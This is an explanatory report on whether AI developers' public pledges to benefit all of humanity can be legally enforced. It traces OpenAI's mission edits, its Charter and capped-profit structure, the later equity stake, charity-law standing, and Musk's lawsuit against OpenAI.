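# AI developers' promises to benefit all of humanity, and whether they can be enforced

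## What have AI developers promised humanity, and what makes a promise enforceable?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have told the public that their work will benefit all of humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar purpose in its corporate charter. Such a public statement is a pledge, even if no law backs it. If a developer grew very rich and did little for most people, could anyone use the pledge to make it do more?

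The answer matters most to people who neither buy a developer's products nor own its shares. A customer has a contract with the company, and a shareholder usually has a vote and a claim on its value. A poor farmer in another country has only the promise and whatever legal structure the company has created to support it, which is elaborate at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the companies have promised

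The oldest of these pledges dates from December 11, 2015, when Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, a new nonprofit research company. They wrote in the launch statement (OpenAI, 2015) that it would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and that it would be free of any pressure to produce a financial return. It aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

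Someone has since edited that statement. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), a news story from the following day, quoted OpenAI's website as wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, quoted the same words for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. OpenAI's page still has its original date, but the phrase is now "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely".

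OpenAI's present mission is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as the chair of its board wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). According to Taylor, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, shares this mission with OpenAI Group, the for-profit company it controls. The Foundation's website had the same sentence at the top in October 2026.

Anthropic wrote its promise into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company under state law. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's sentence looks similar, but its verb is "ensure", so it promises an outcome, while Anthropic's describes an activity and its purpose. A company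 could do everything in Anthropic's sentence and humanity could still end up worse off, which would be a failure under OpenAI's sentence, read literally.

Other developers have made looser statements. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes itself as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", and says on the page for its short film *Finding humour in AI* that its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wants to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone" (superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability). A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he added that everyone would have "free or affordable access". Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and set the price of extra computing power by auction.

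xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made its promise through a legal form and then gave the form up. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to the public as well as to its owners. Its stated purpose, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". In May 2024 xAI ended that status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed the news the following year from a CNBC report on state records.

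Promises like these are older than the AI companies. When Google prepared to go public in 2004, its founders put a letter to investors at the front of the company's *Form S-1* (2004). In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, they wrote "Don't be evil" and said shareholders would do better in the long run with a company that did good in the world, even if it gave up some short-term gains. They also said they intended to give a new foundation about 1% of Google's equity and profits "in some form". The motto had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it.

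### How OpenAI's mission changed in its tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit must file a tax return, Form 990, with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The form has a box for a brief description of the organization's mission or most significant activities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's blog post, collects OpenAI's entries for each year from 2016 to 2024.

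| Tax year | OpenAI's mission text |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to "benefit humanity as a whole", to help the world build "safe AI technology", to spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, and to share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaces "most likely to benefit" with "benefits"; OpenAI will now build and deploy safe AI itself |
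| 2022 | Adds "safely", giving "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence: AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The tax returns confirm the main changes. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021), covering 2020, has "benefit humanity" without "as a whole". The *Form 990* for 2023 still contains "safely", the clause about financial return and the clause about wide and even distribution. The mission line of the *Form 990* for 2024 omits all three. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed that return on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the company finished its restructuring.

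Most of the commentary has been about the deletion of "safely". In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, took the deletion as a signal that profit now ranks above safety, and argued that boards will be harder to hold to account for a goal their mission no longer mentions. The record supports a milder version of this. "Safely" had been in the phrase for only two filings, although "safe AI" had been in the text since 2016. Further down the 2024 return, OpenAI still wrote of developing "safe, effective, and productive" AI. Ebrahim also pointed out that the 2025 restructuring came with separate conditions on safety.

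The loss of the clause about distribution may matter more to people who aren't customers. Until 2023, OpenAI told the tax agency that it wanted the benefits of AI to spread as widely and evenly as possible. The new sentence adds "all of" but has no equivalent of "evenly", so it arguably covers more people but is vaguer about how much each should receive.

OpenAI also wrote in both returns that each of its related organizations is "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. If so, the mission's wording affects the whole group. But the mission statement on a tax form is a summary, and changing it does not by itself change the certificate of incorporation, which sets the nonprofit's legal purpose.

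### Five readings of "benefit all of humanity"

Even a fixed wording would not settle what counts as a benefit. The phrase "benefit all of humanity" has at least five meanings, and the companies often mix several of them in one document.

The narrowest promise is that AI should do no catastrophic harm. A developer keeps this promise if humanity comes through the arrival of AGI alive and in control of its own affairs, regardless of who ends up with the money. The 2015 launch statement expresses this concern, saying it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Anthropic's filing does too, in a passage quoted by Ortutay about helping to bring humanity "safely into an era" of transformative AI.

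By benefiting humanity, a developer can also mean making its products available. Meta's promise of free versions for billions of people is one example. Similarly, OpenAI's 2024 return listed the free release of a model, o1-mini, under the company's commitment to making the benefit of AI widely available. This kind of promise depends on who can use the product, regardless of who profits from it.

"Humanity as a whole" suggests total welfare, which is everyone's gains minus everyone's losses. If nine people gain 10 units each and a tenth loses 20, the total rises by 70, so humanity as a whole is better off even though one person is worse off. "All of humanity" is ambiguous because it can mean either the total or each person. If it means each person, the tenth person's loss breaks the promise.

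Benefiting humanity can also mean sharing the money AI makes. The founders' phrase about building value "for everyone rather than shareholders" fits this reading best, as do later transfers of wealth. Taylor said the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, worth roughly $130 billion in October 2025, would pay for its philanthropy, and Anthropic has pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Not every developer accepts sharing as the goal. Zuckerberg would rather give people the AI itself, and he contrasted Meta's plan with those of rivals under which humanity would "live on a dole" of what AI produces.

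Finally, a developer might benefit people by giving them a say, either over what AI does for them or over how the company develops and distributes it. OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills". Meta wants to let every person direct superintelligence, and expects the future to reflect everyone's values. *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, replied that wide access to Meta's AI need not democratise anything, since Meta might still control the distribution. People who are free to ask a system anything can still have no influence over its price, its rules or whether it is withdrawn.

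A developer can keep its promise on some of these readings and break it on others. Suppose it charges $20 a month for its model, causes no disaster, and sells mostly to drug companies and large agricultural firms, whose discoveries make the world richer. It has kept its promise on the no-catastrophe and total-welfare readings. But it may also have made a maize farmer in a poor country poorer, if the agricultural firms now grow maize so cheaply that the price of her crop falls. She has a cheap phone but cannot pay for a subscription, so the model is no use to her even though it is on sale to everyone. She also has no share of the profits and no voice in the company.

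If the developer adds a free version, it also keeps the availability promise, provided she can afford the mobile data and the model works in her language. The profits still go to the shareholders. If the developer also endows a foundation that pays for rain forecasts in her district, some of the gains reach her without her buying anything. This part of the example is realistic, since the OpenAI Foundation published an item on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers in September 2026. She would still have no say over what the foundation funds or whether the forecasts continue next season.

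The readings can also conflict. A developer that withholds its newest model because it judges it too dangerous to release serves the first reading at the expense of the second. It could cite "benefit all of humanity" to justify either releasing or withholding the model.

### Four conditions of an enforceable promise

A promise is enforceable, in the sense that matters for the farmer, when it meets four conditions. The duty is definite enough for a judge to tell whether the promisor has broken it. Some person or body has standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A court can order a useful remedy. Finally, limits on amendment prevent the promisor from escaping the duty by rewriting the terms.

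An ordinary contract normally meets all four. Suppose the farmer's cooperative hires a company to drill a 60-metre well by June 1 for $8,000. The cooperative pays $2,000 in advance, and the company never comes.

The duty is definite, because the contract gives a depth, a date and a price. On June 2 anyone can see that there is no well. The cooperative has standing because it is a party to the contract. Suppose the cheapest replacement driller charges $11,000. The cooperative had only $6,000 left to pay under the contract, so the same well will now cost it $5,000 more, and a court would ordinarily award it that sum as damages. Judges can also order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance, but in common-law countries such as the United States they mostly keep that for cases where money would be a poor substitute, such as the sale of a particular piece of land.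 The last condition also holds, because the driller cannot decide that 30 metres is enough without the cooperative's agreement.

Any one of four problems could make a contract like this hard to enforce or not worth enforcing. If the driller had promised only to "work towards better water for the village", it could cite a leaflet on hygiene as compliance, and a judge would have little to measure it against. If the duty is clear but the person complaining is a herder from the next valley who had hoped to water cattle at the well, the problem is standing. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract when the parties intended to benefit that outsider, and generally refuse when the benefit would have been a side effect. If a court upheld a clause limiting the driller's liability to $50, the cooperative would have a sound claim that is hardly worth bringing. And if the driller may revise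 the terms whenever it likes, it has promised almost nothing, and lawyers call such a promise illusory.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. Duties also vary in kind. The driller owes a result, but a promisor may owe only a process, such as considering the village's interests before choosing where to drill. That duty can be definite, and a court can check whether the driller followed the process, but the village may still end up without a well.

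Public pledges are also hard to enforce because a contract in common-law countries normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something to the other. If the drilling company announced on its website that it would bring water to everyone in the district, a court would usually find no contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return. There is an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result, such as a family that filled in its old well because the company told them a new one was coming. Someone who only heard of the promise, or never heard of it, cannot use this exception.

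The same four conditions apply to a mission statement. A clear duty would specify how much benefit a developer owes, to whom and by when. Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. On standing and remedy, Willison notes that the mission line in a tax return has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The body that can act on the line is therefore a tax agency, and its sanction is to withdraw the exemption. That threat might make a nonprofit behave better, but it would not send anything to a farmer. On amendment, OpenAI rewrote the line five times in eight years, and xAI dropped its whole legal status within about a year of its founding.

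Mission statements do not stand alone, however. Behind some of them are legal forms with stronger duties and stricter rules about change.

### The legal forms behind the pledges

A charity is an organization whose assets the law dedicates to a public purpose, called its charitable purpose. It has no shareholders, and its board members may not take a share of its earnings, as Ebrahim explains. In the United States, a state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, supervises how charities use their assets. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and the OpenAI Foundation is still one.

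A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can pay profits to its shareholders. But according to Anthropic's filing, a PBC's directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware PBCs.

Trustees normally hold property for particular people and owe them a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. Those people can sue if the trustees breach it. A purpose trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, so someone else must have the power to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect part of the company's board, is a purpose trust.

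A contract binds the parties that agree to it, and they can choose its amounts, dates and triggers. An outsider can sometimes enforce it too, if the parties meant it to benefit that outsider. The windfall clause, which researchers have proposed, would use a contract to commit a developer in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits.

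## Did OpenAI's Charter and its cap on profits bind it to share its gains?

OpenAI has a one-sentence mission, but it also made two more detailed promises about who would gain from its work. In 2018 it published a Charter, a page of principles for carrying out the mission, and in 2019 it capped how much investors could earn. Only the cap set a specific amount, and until 2025 any profits above that amount belonged by contract to a charity.

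### What OpenAI committed to in the Charter

In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to bring about AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI could therefore fulfill its mission without building AGI or profiting from it.

In the Charter's first commitment, headed "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" to ensure AGI is used for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Despite its heading, the commitment is about how people use AGI and contains nothing on prices, revenue or shares. OpenAI could honour it by refusing to sell AGI to a dictator, for example, and still keep all its earnings from other customers.

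Under the same heading, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Humanity cannot sue over a breach the way a trust's beneficiaries can, and a company does not ordinarily acquire a fiduciary duty by announcing one on its website. The statement fits the nonprofit's directors fairly well, because the law already requires them to serve its charitable purpose, but it fits investors badly. OpenAI went on to say that it would need substantial resources and would "minimize" conflicts of interest, which is a weaker promise than avoiding them.

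In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promises to drop out and help a rival that is "value-aligned" and careful about safety, if the rival is about to reach AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter gives a rough trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees and law professors, asked whether OpenAI's position was that no other leading AI company shared its mission.

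OpenAI also wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. That reason to keep racing is in tension with the promise to stop. OpenAI promised to cooperate with other institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 this meant publishing most of its research, though it already expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

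### The Charter's legal force

The Charter is a web page that OpenAI wrote by itself and can change without anyone else's consent. But the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, in the April 2020 version that Not For Private Gain quoted, contains the same mission sentence and excludes "the private gain of any person". The mission therefore has legal force without the Charter. The Charter's other promises, about rivals, conflicts of interest and concentrated power, needed another legal basis to be binding.

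OpenAI wrote the Charter's priority into contracts. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the Charter first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. In a follow-up letter, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the operating agreement, or governing contract, of the limited liability company (LLC) that later took over the business. It said that the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The same notice opens OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the company that held employees' stakes.

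So the Charter bound OpenAI's business while those contracts lasted. The nonprofit managed the LLC, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervised the nonprofit, which gave the duty outside enforcers. But the duty was only to rank the mission above profit. And the quoted words don't specify a version of the Charter, so OpenAI could arguably have changed the duty by editing it. The LLC became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Five months earlier, Not For Private Gain had warned that such a company would have no equivalent duty unless OpenAI wrote one into its certificate.

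OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) cited it as the document that states its mission, and it was still on the company's website in August 2026. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out a new statement of what OpenAI stands for in *Our principles*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described this as a rewriting of the company's principles, more political in tone and more concerned with present problems than with a future AGI.

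### How the capped-profit company worked

By early 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give. It created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money and that the nonprofit's board would control. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed limit, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI negotiated each limit separately and expected the limits to be lower in later rounds.

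OpenAI's board also had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts to investors and employees.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a 100-fold cap, so it can collect at most $1 billion. If its share of the company's payouts would otherwise come to $400 million, the cap makes no difference and the nonprofit gets nothing extra. If its share would come to $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the other $2 billion goes to the nonprofit. The University of Michigan had such a deal. The Next Web reported from court documents that it invested $20 million with a limit of $2 billion, which the contracts called the "target redemption value".

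However, nobody could insist on being paid. The notice at the top of the operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to do so, and could put all its cash back into research. Investors could lose everything, and the notice advised them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". These terms protected the mission against impatient investors but did not oblige OpenAI to share anything with the public. If the company reinvested every dollar, the nonprofit would receive no cash either.

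Michigan and other early investors would receive any payouts from the company before Microsoft did, according to Particle.news (2026), which summarised a Business Insider report on a court exhibit. The nonprofit also had a limited claim, but its main entitlement was the residual, meaning whatever remained after every investor had reached its limit.

### How the limits grew

Some people saw early on that the limits might not hold. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that a cap of 100 times wouldn't later become 1,000 times.

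The multiples went down for later investments, as OpenAI had said they would. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lists the limits on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft could earn up to 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to 6 times both the $2 billion it added in 2021 and the $10 billion it added in 2023. Those limits of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to $92 billion, which matches the target in Microsoft planning documents that Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial.

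But the limits could also rise. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathered the evidence, noted that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The trial confirmed it, at least for Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 put the company's target at $92 billion, to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it in full. At 20% a year, $92 billion more than doubles in four years.

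Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the terms in court. When Musk's lawyer remarked on the $92 billion, Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft could have lost its money. That risk is a fair reason for a high limit, but less clearly a reason for the limit to keep rising after the investor has taken the risk.

In May 2023, four months after that memo, Sam Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, and that the nonprofit kept all residual value for humanity. The commitments were binding, but they were contract terms, which the parties can normally change by agreement. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

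Investors could refuse a lower limit on their profits, but hardly anyone had a reason to refuse a higher one. The early investors were to be paid before Microsoft, so raising Microsoft's limit cost them nothing. It cost the nonprofit, which was to be paid last. A 20% rise on a $92 billion limit adds $18.4 billion in the first year alone, if the company earns enough to pay it. The nonprofit's directors could have objected, but they also controlled the company that needed the money. The farmer had no contract with the investors, the company or the nonprofit. The attorneys general could have challenged the directors for neglecting the charity's purpose. Musk tried to enforce that purpose himself, but KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, which had argued that he sued too late.

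### A cap compared with a fixed stake

In its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI removed the cap on profits by giving investors ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received a 26% stake. Whether that was a good exchange for the public depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Let V be the total value available to everyone with a claim on the company, and let C be the total owed to capped investors. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until V reaches C, and V − C after that. With a 26% stake it gets 0.26V whatever happens. The cap is better for the nonprofit when

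V − C > 0.26V, which means 0.74V > C, or V > C/0.74.

OpenAI has never published C, but trial testimony revealed part of the answer. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits, as Luciano-Adams reported. Of this, $6.08 billion was the nonprofit's limited claim, set at 100 times the $60.8 million valuation of the intellectual property it had contributed. That leaves about $269 billion for everyone else. Dividing that by 0.74 gives a crossover of about $363 billion.

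Below the crossover, the nonprofit does better with the stake. If OpenAI were worth $200 billion, a 26% stake would be worth $52 billion, while under the cap the nonprofit could get at most its $6 billion claim. Above the crossover, the cap quickly becomes much better for the nonprofit. At $10 trillion, the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, while the nonprofit would get about $9.7 trillion under the cap. As the company's value grows, the public's share under the cap approaches 100% instead of staying at 26%.

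The annual rises weaken this result because they increase C. The sources differ on which limits rose. Ithildin lists the 20% rise only for Microsoft's $60 billion limit from 2023, while Luciano-Adams describes it as applying to the full $92 billion, and Schizer spoke of increases for investors generally. The table gives the crossover both if only the $60 billion grew and if everything owed to outsiders did, assuming that OpenAI pays nothing in the meantime.

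| Number of 20% rises | Crossover if only $60 billion grows | Crossover if all outside claims grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $363 billion | $363 billion |
| 2 | $399 billion | $523 billion |
| 5 | $484 billion | $904 billion |
| 10 | $784 billion | $2,250 billion |

By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, above the crossover in most of these cases. But if all outside claims had grown, the fifth rise would have raised the crossover above that valuation. A limit that grows by 20% a year leaves something for the public only if the company grows faster or pays its investors off early.

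These figures are rough because they leave out limits agreed after 2023, later share issues that dilute the 26%, and any warrants (rights to receive more shares in future). They also treat a market valuation as money OpenAI could hand out.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap, and what critics replied

OpenAI's public explanation, in a May 2025 announcement quoted in Not For Private Gain, was that the capped-profit structure had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". There is some logic in this. A cap on one company's investors covers most of the wealth from AGI if that company captures most of it. If ten companies divide the wealth, the cap covers much less and makes it harder for that company to compete for funding.

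OpenAI had also told a court the previous month that its rivals could offer staff and investors conventional shares, and that investors found capped interests unfamiliar. In its latest fundraising, some investors had insisted on terms that would let them drop funding commitments or take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

OpenAI's value may itself depend on its structure, which affects the comparison. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake is worth about $222 billion. If the 2023 profit caps had never risen, the nonprofit would have received that much only if OpenAI had become worth at least $490 billion. The nonprofit is therefore better off with the stake if investors would have refused to fund a capped company and OpenAI would have stalled below that value.

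Critics saw the cap as the rule that assigned extreme profits to the public, and argued that nothing in the proposed structure replaced it. Not For Private Gain wrote that removing the cap might amount to "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. It also quoted Altman's earlier remark that OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that it was not acceptable for one group of investors to have that. When the restructuring closed, Fortune (2025) reported a similar objection that profits which should have served a charitable purpose might go to venture investors, founders and employees.

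OpenAI had one other rule of this kind. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". That rule covered control of the technology, and only the cap dealt directly with the money. The critics are therefore right about extreme profits under the rule OpenAI announced in 2019, when the limits were fixed multiples. Their case is weaker against the 2023 terms, under which Microsoft's limit was already growing. Even under the original cap, the excess profits would have gone to the nonprofit, whose directors would have decided how much, if any, reached people in other countries.

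## Who can enforce a charity's duty to humanity in court?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit can choose how to pursue its mission, but they cannot lawfully drop it. A judge can hold them to it only if someone with standing sues, and charity law gives standing to very few people. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, spent almost two years trying to enforce its mission as a donor.

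### How the law ties a charity's assets to its purpose

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California, so the law of both states matters. Under section 102(a)(3) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a corporation must state its purposes in its certificate of incorporation. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. California's courts treat all of a charitable corporation's assets as held in trust for the purposes in its founding documents.

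Courts can be strict about holding a charity to its stated purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California charity that existed to run a hospital leased the hospital out and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics were a good cause, but the court held that the charity could not give up running a hospital to pay for them.

The judges could tell that the charity was departing from its purpose because "a hospital" is specific. "Benefits all of humanity" could cover a hospital, a clinic, an AI laboratory or a rain forecast, so OpenAI's directors could greatly change what it does without departing from its purpose. They would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if they transferred OpenAI's charitable assets to private owners for less than the assets were worth.

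A charitable trust has to benefit the public, or a broad and indefinite part of it, so unlike an ordinary trust it has no particular beneficiaries who could sue. If any member of the public could sue, a charity might spend its money defending lawsuits. California's Supreme Court had this in mind in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), when it spoke of protecting charities from "harassing litigation".

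Courts sometimes make an exception for a small group with a clear stake. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the highest local court in Washington, DC, let elderly women of modest means sue over a charity that existed to house people like them. The farmer, by contrast, is one of about eight billion people whom OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, and her interest in it is no different from anyone else's.

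### Who can sue

Section 5142(a) of California's Corporations Code lists the people who can ask a court to remedy a breach of a charitable trust. Case law adds some others.

| Who can sue | Legal basis in California | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | Section 5142(a)(5) | Free to decide not to act |
| The charity, an officer or a director | Section 5142(a)(1)–(3) | Often the same people whose conduct is in question |
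| Someone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Section 5142(a)(4) | Must have a specific claim, such as a right to get land back if the charity misuses it |
| Someone with a "special interest", including some donors | *Holt* and later cases | No firm rule on which donors qualify |
| A relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue | Section 5142(a)(5) | Needs the attorney general's permission |

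Delaware relies mainly on its attorney general, who was among those suing in *Oberly v. Kirby*.

A single dissenting director can be a useful enforcer, because directors see what the public cannot. The other directors might try to end the dissenter's lawsuit by voting them off the board, but California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has already sued does not automatically lose standing by leaving. The director must still sue before leaving. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, so he needed another basis for standing.

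### Musk's theory that his gifts created a trust

Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust with its own terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the evidence in a January 2026 order, available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. He said he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source (it would publish its technology for anyone to use) and would stay a nonprofit.

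No contract recorded those terms, so the case depended on emails and private notes. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in November Brockman wrote in his own files that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp here means a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

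To have standing to sue, Musk needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates one. If a donor instead gives for a charity's general purposes, the charity must still use the gift for those purposes, but the donor has not created a trust and ordinarily has no right to enforce one. OpenAI (2025) argued in an October 2025 motion that Musk lacked standing and that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce".

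Musk also tried to rely on section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity that accepts a contribution to use it for the purpose it declared when it asked for the money. According to MLex, a legal news service, OpenAI replied that there was "no legal or factual basis" for finding a trust under the state's law on charitable solicitations. If Musk's argument is right, people who gave small sums in response to OpenAI's public statements might have created trusts too, but the argument would not help anyone who gave nothing.

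### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk sued in federal court in California in August 2024. That November he asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's planned restructuring until a trial. To get it, he had to show that he was likely to win.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025, to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Courthouse News reported that she noted there were emails but no gift agreement, though she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw signs that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

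The ruling was a mixed result for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted the judge as writing that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of equities (the comparison of harm to each side) "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". She also offered an early trial. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Piedmont Exedra (*Injunction malfunction*, 2025) that the decision was really a win for Musk, because the judge thought there might well be both a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan.

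### The judge's ruling on donors

In the January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing as a donor and rejected OpenAI's attempt to end the case without a trial.

California's older authorities left some doubt about who could sue to enforce a charitable trust. Until *Holt*, only the attorney general could. *Holt* extended standing to people with a special interest, and in 2005 a state appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart surgery but had not appointed a qualified person. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, was published in 1959 and expressly barred the settlor (the person who creates a trust) from suing over a charitable one. The third edition, which the judge followed, lists the settlor among those who can sue.

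OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money by donating through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at institutions such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which take ownership of the donor's money and later pass it to charities on the donor's advice. Gonzalez Rogers replied that denying standing for this reason would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts. OpenAI also claimed that section 5142 does not apply to a Delaware corporation. She rejected this claim because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California.

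On this reasoning, a future donor could create a small enforceable duty. Suppose someone gave the OpenAI Foundation $1 million on the written condition that it pay for rain forecasts in the farmer's district, and the Foundation accepted. If it spent the money on something else, the donor could ask a court to enforce the condition. The farmer still could not sue, and the condition would not apply to the Foundation's other assets.

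However, Musk could not sue on the charity's behalf. In May 2025 the judge had dismissed his derivative claims, in which a member or outsider sues to recover something for the organization rather than for himself. This made it hard for him to seek a remedy that would have helped the public.

### The claims and remedies Musk pursued

Musk began with 26 claims. The judge set some aside for a second phase, mostly those about competition. Tech Brew (2026) reported that only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained in the first phase when the trial opened. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

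Musk changed the remedy he sought shortly before the trial. According to a filing by OpenAI (2026), the only remedy he identified in January 2026 was for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His expert had multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, then estimated how much of the result was due to Musk's gifts. On this theory, a suit to protect the charity would have transferred much of its wealth to one of its founders.

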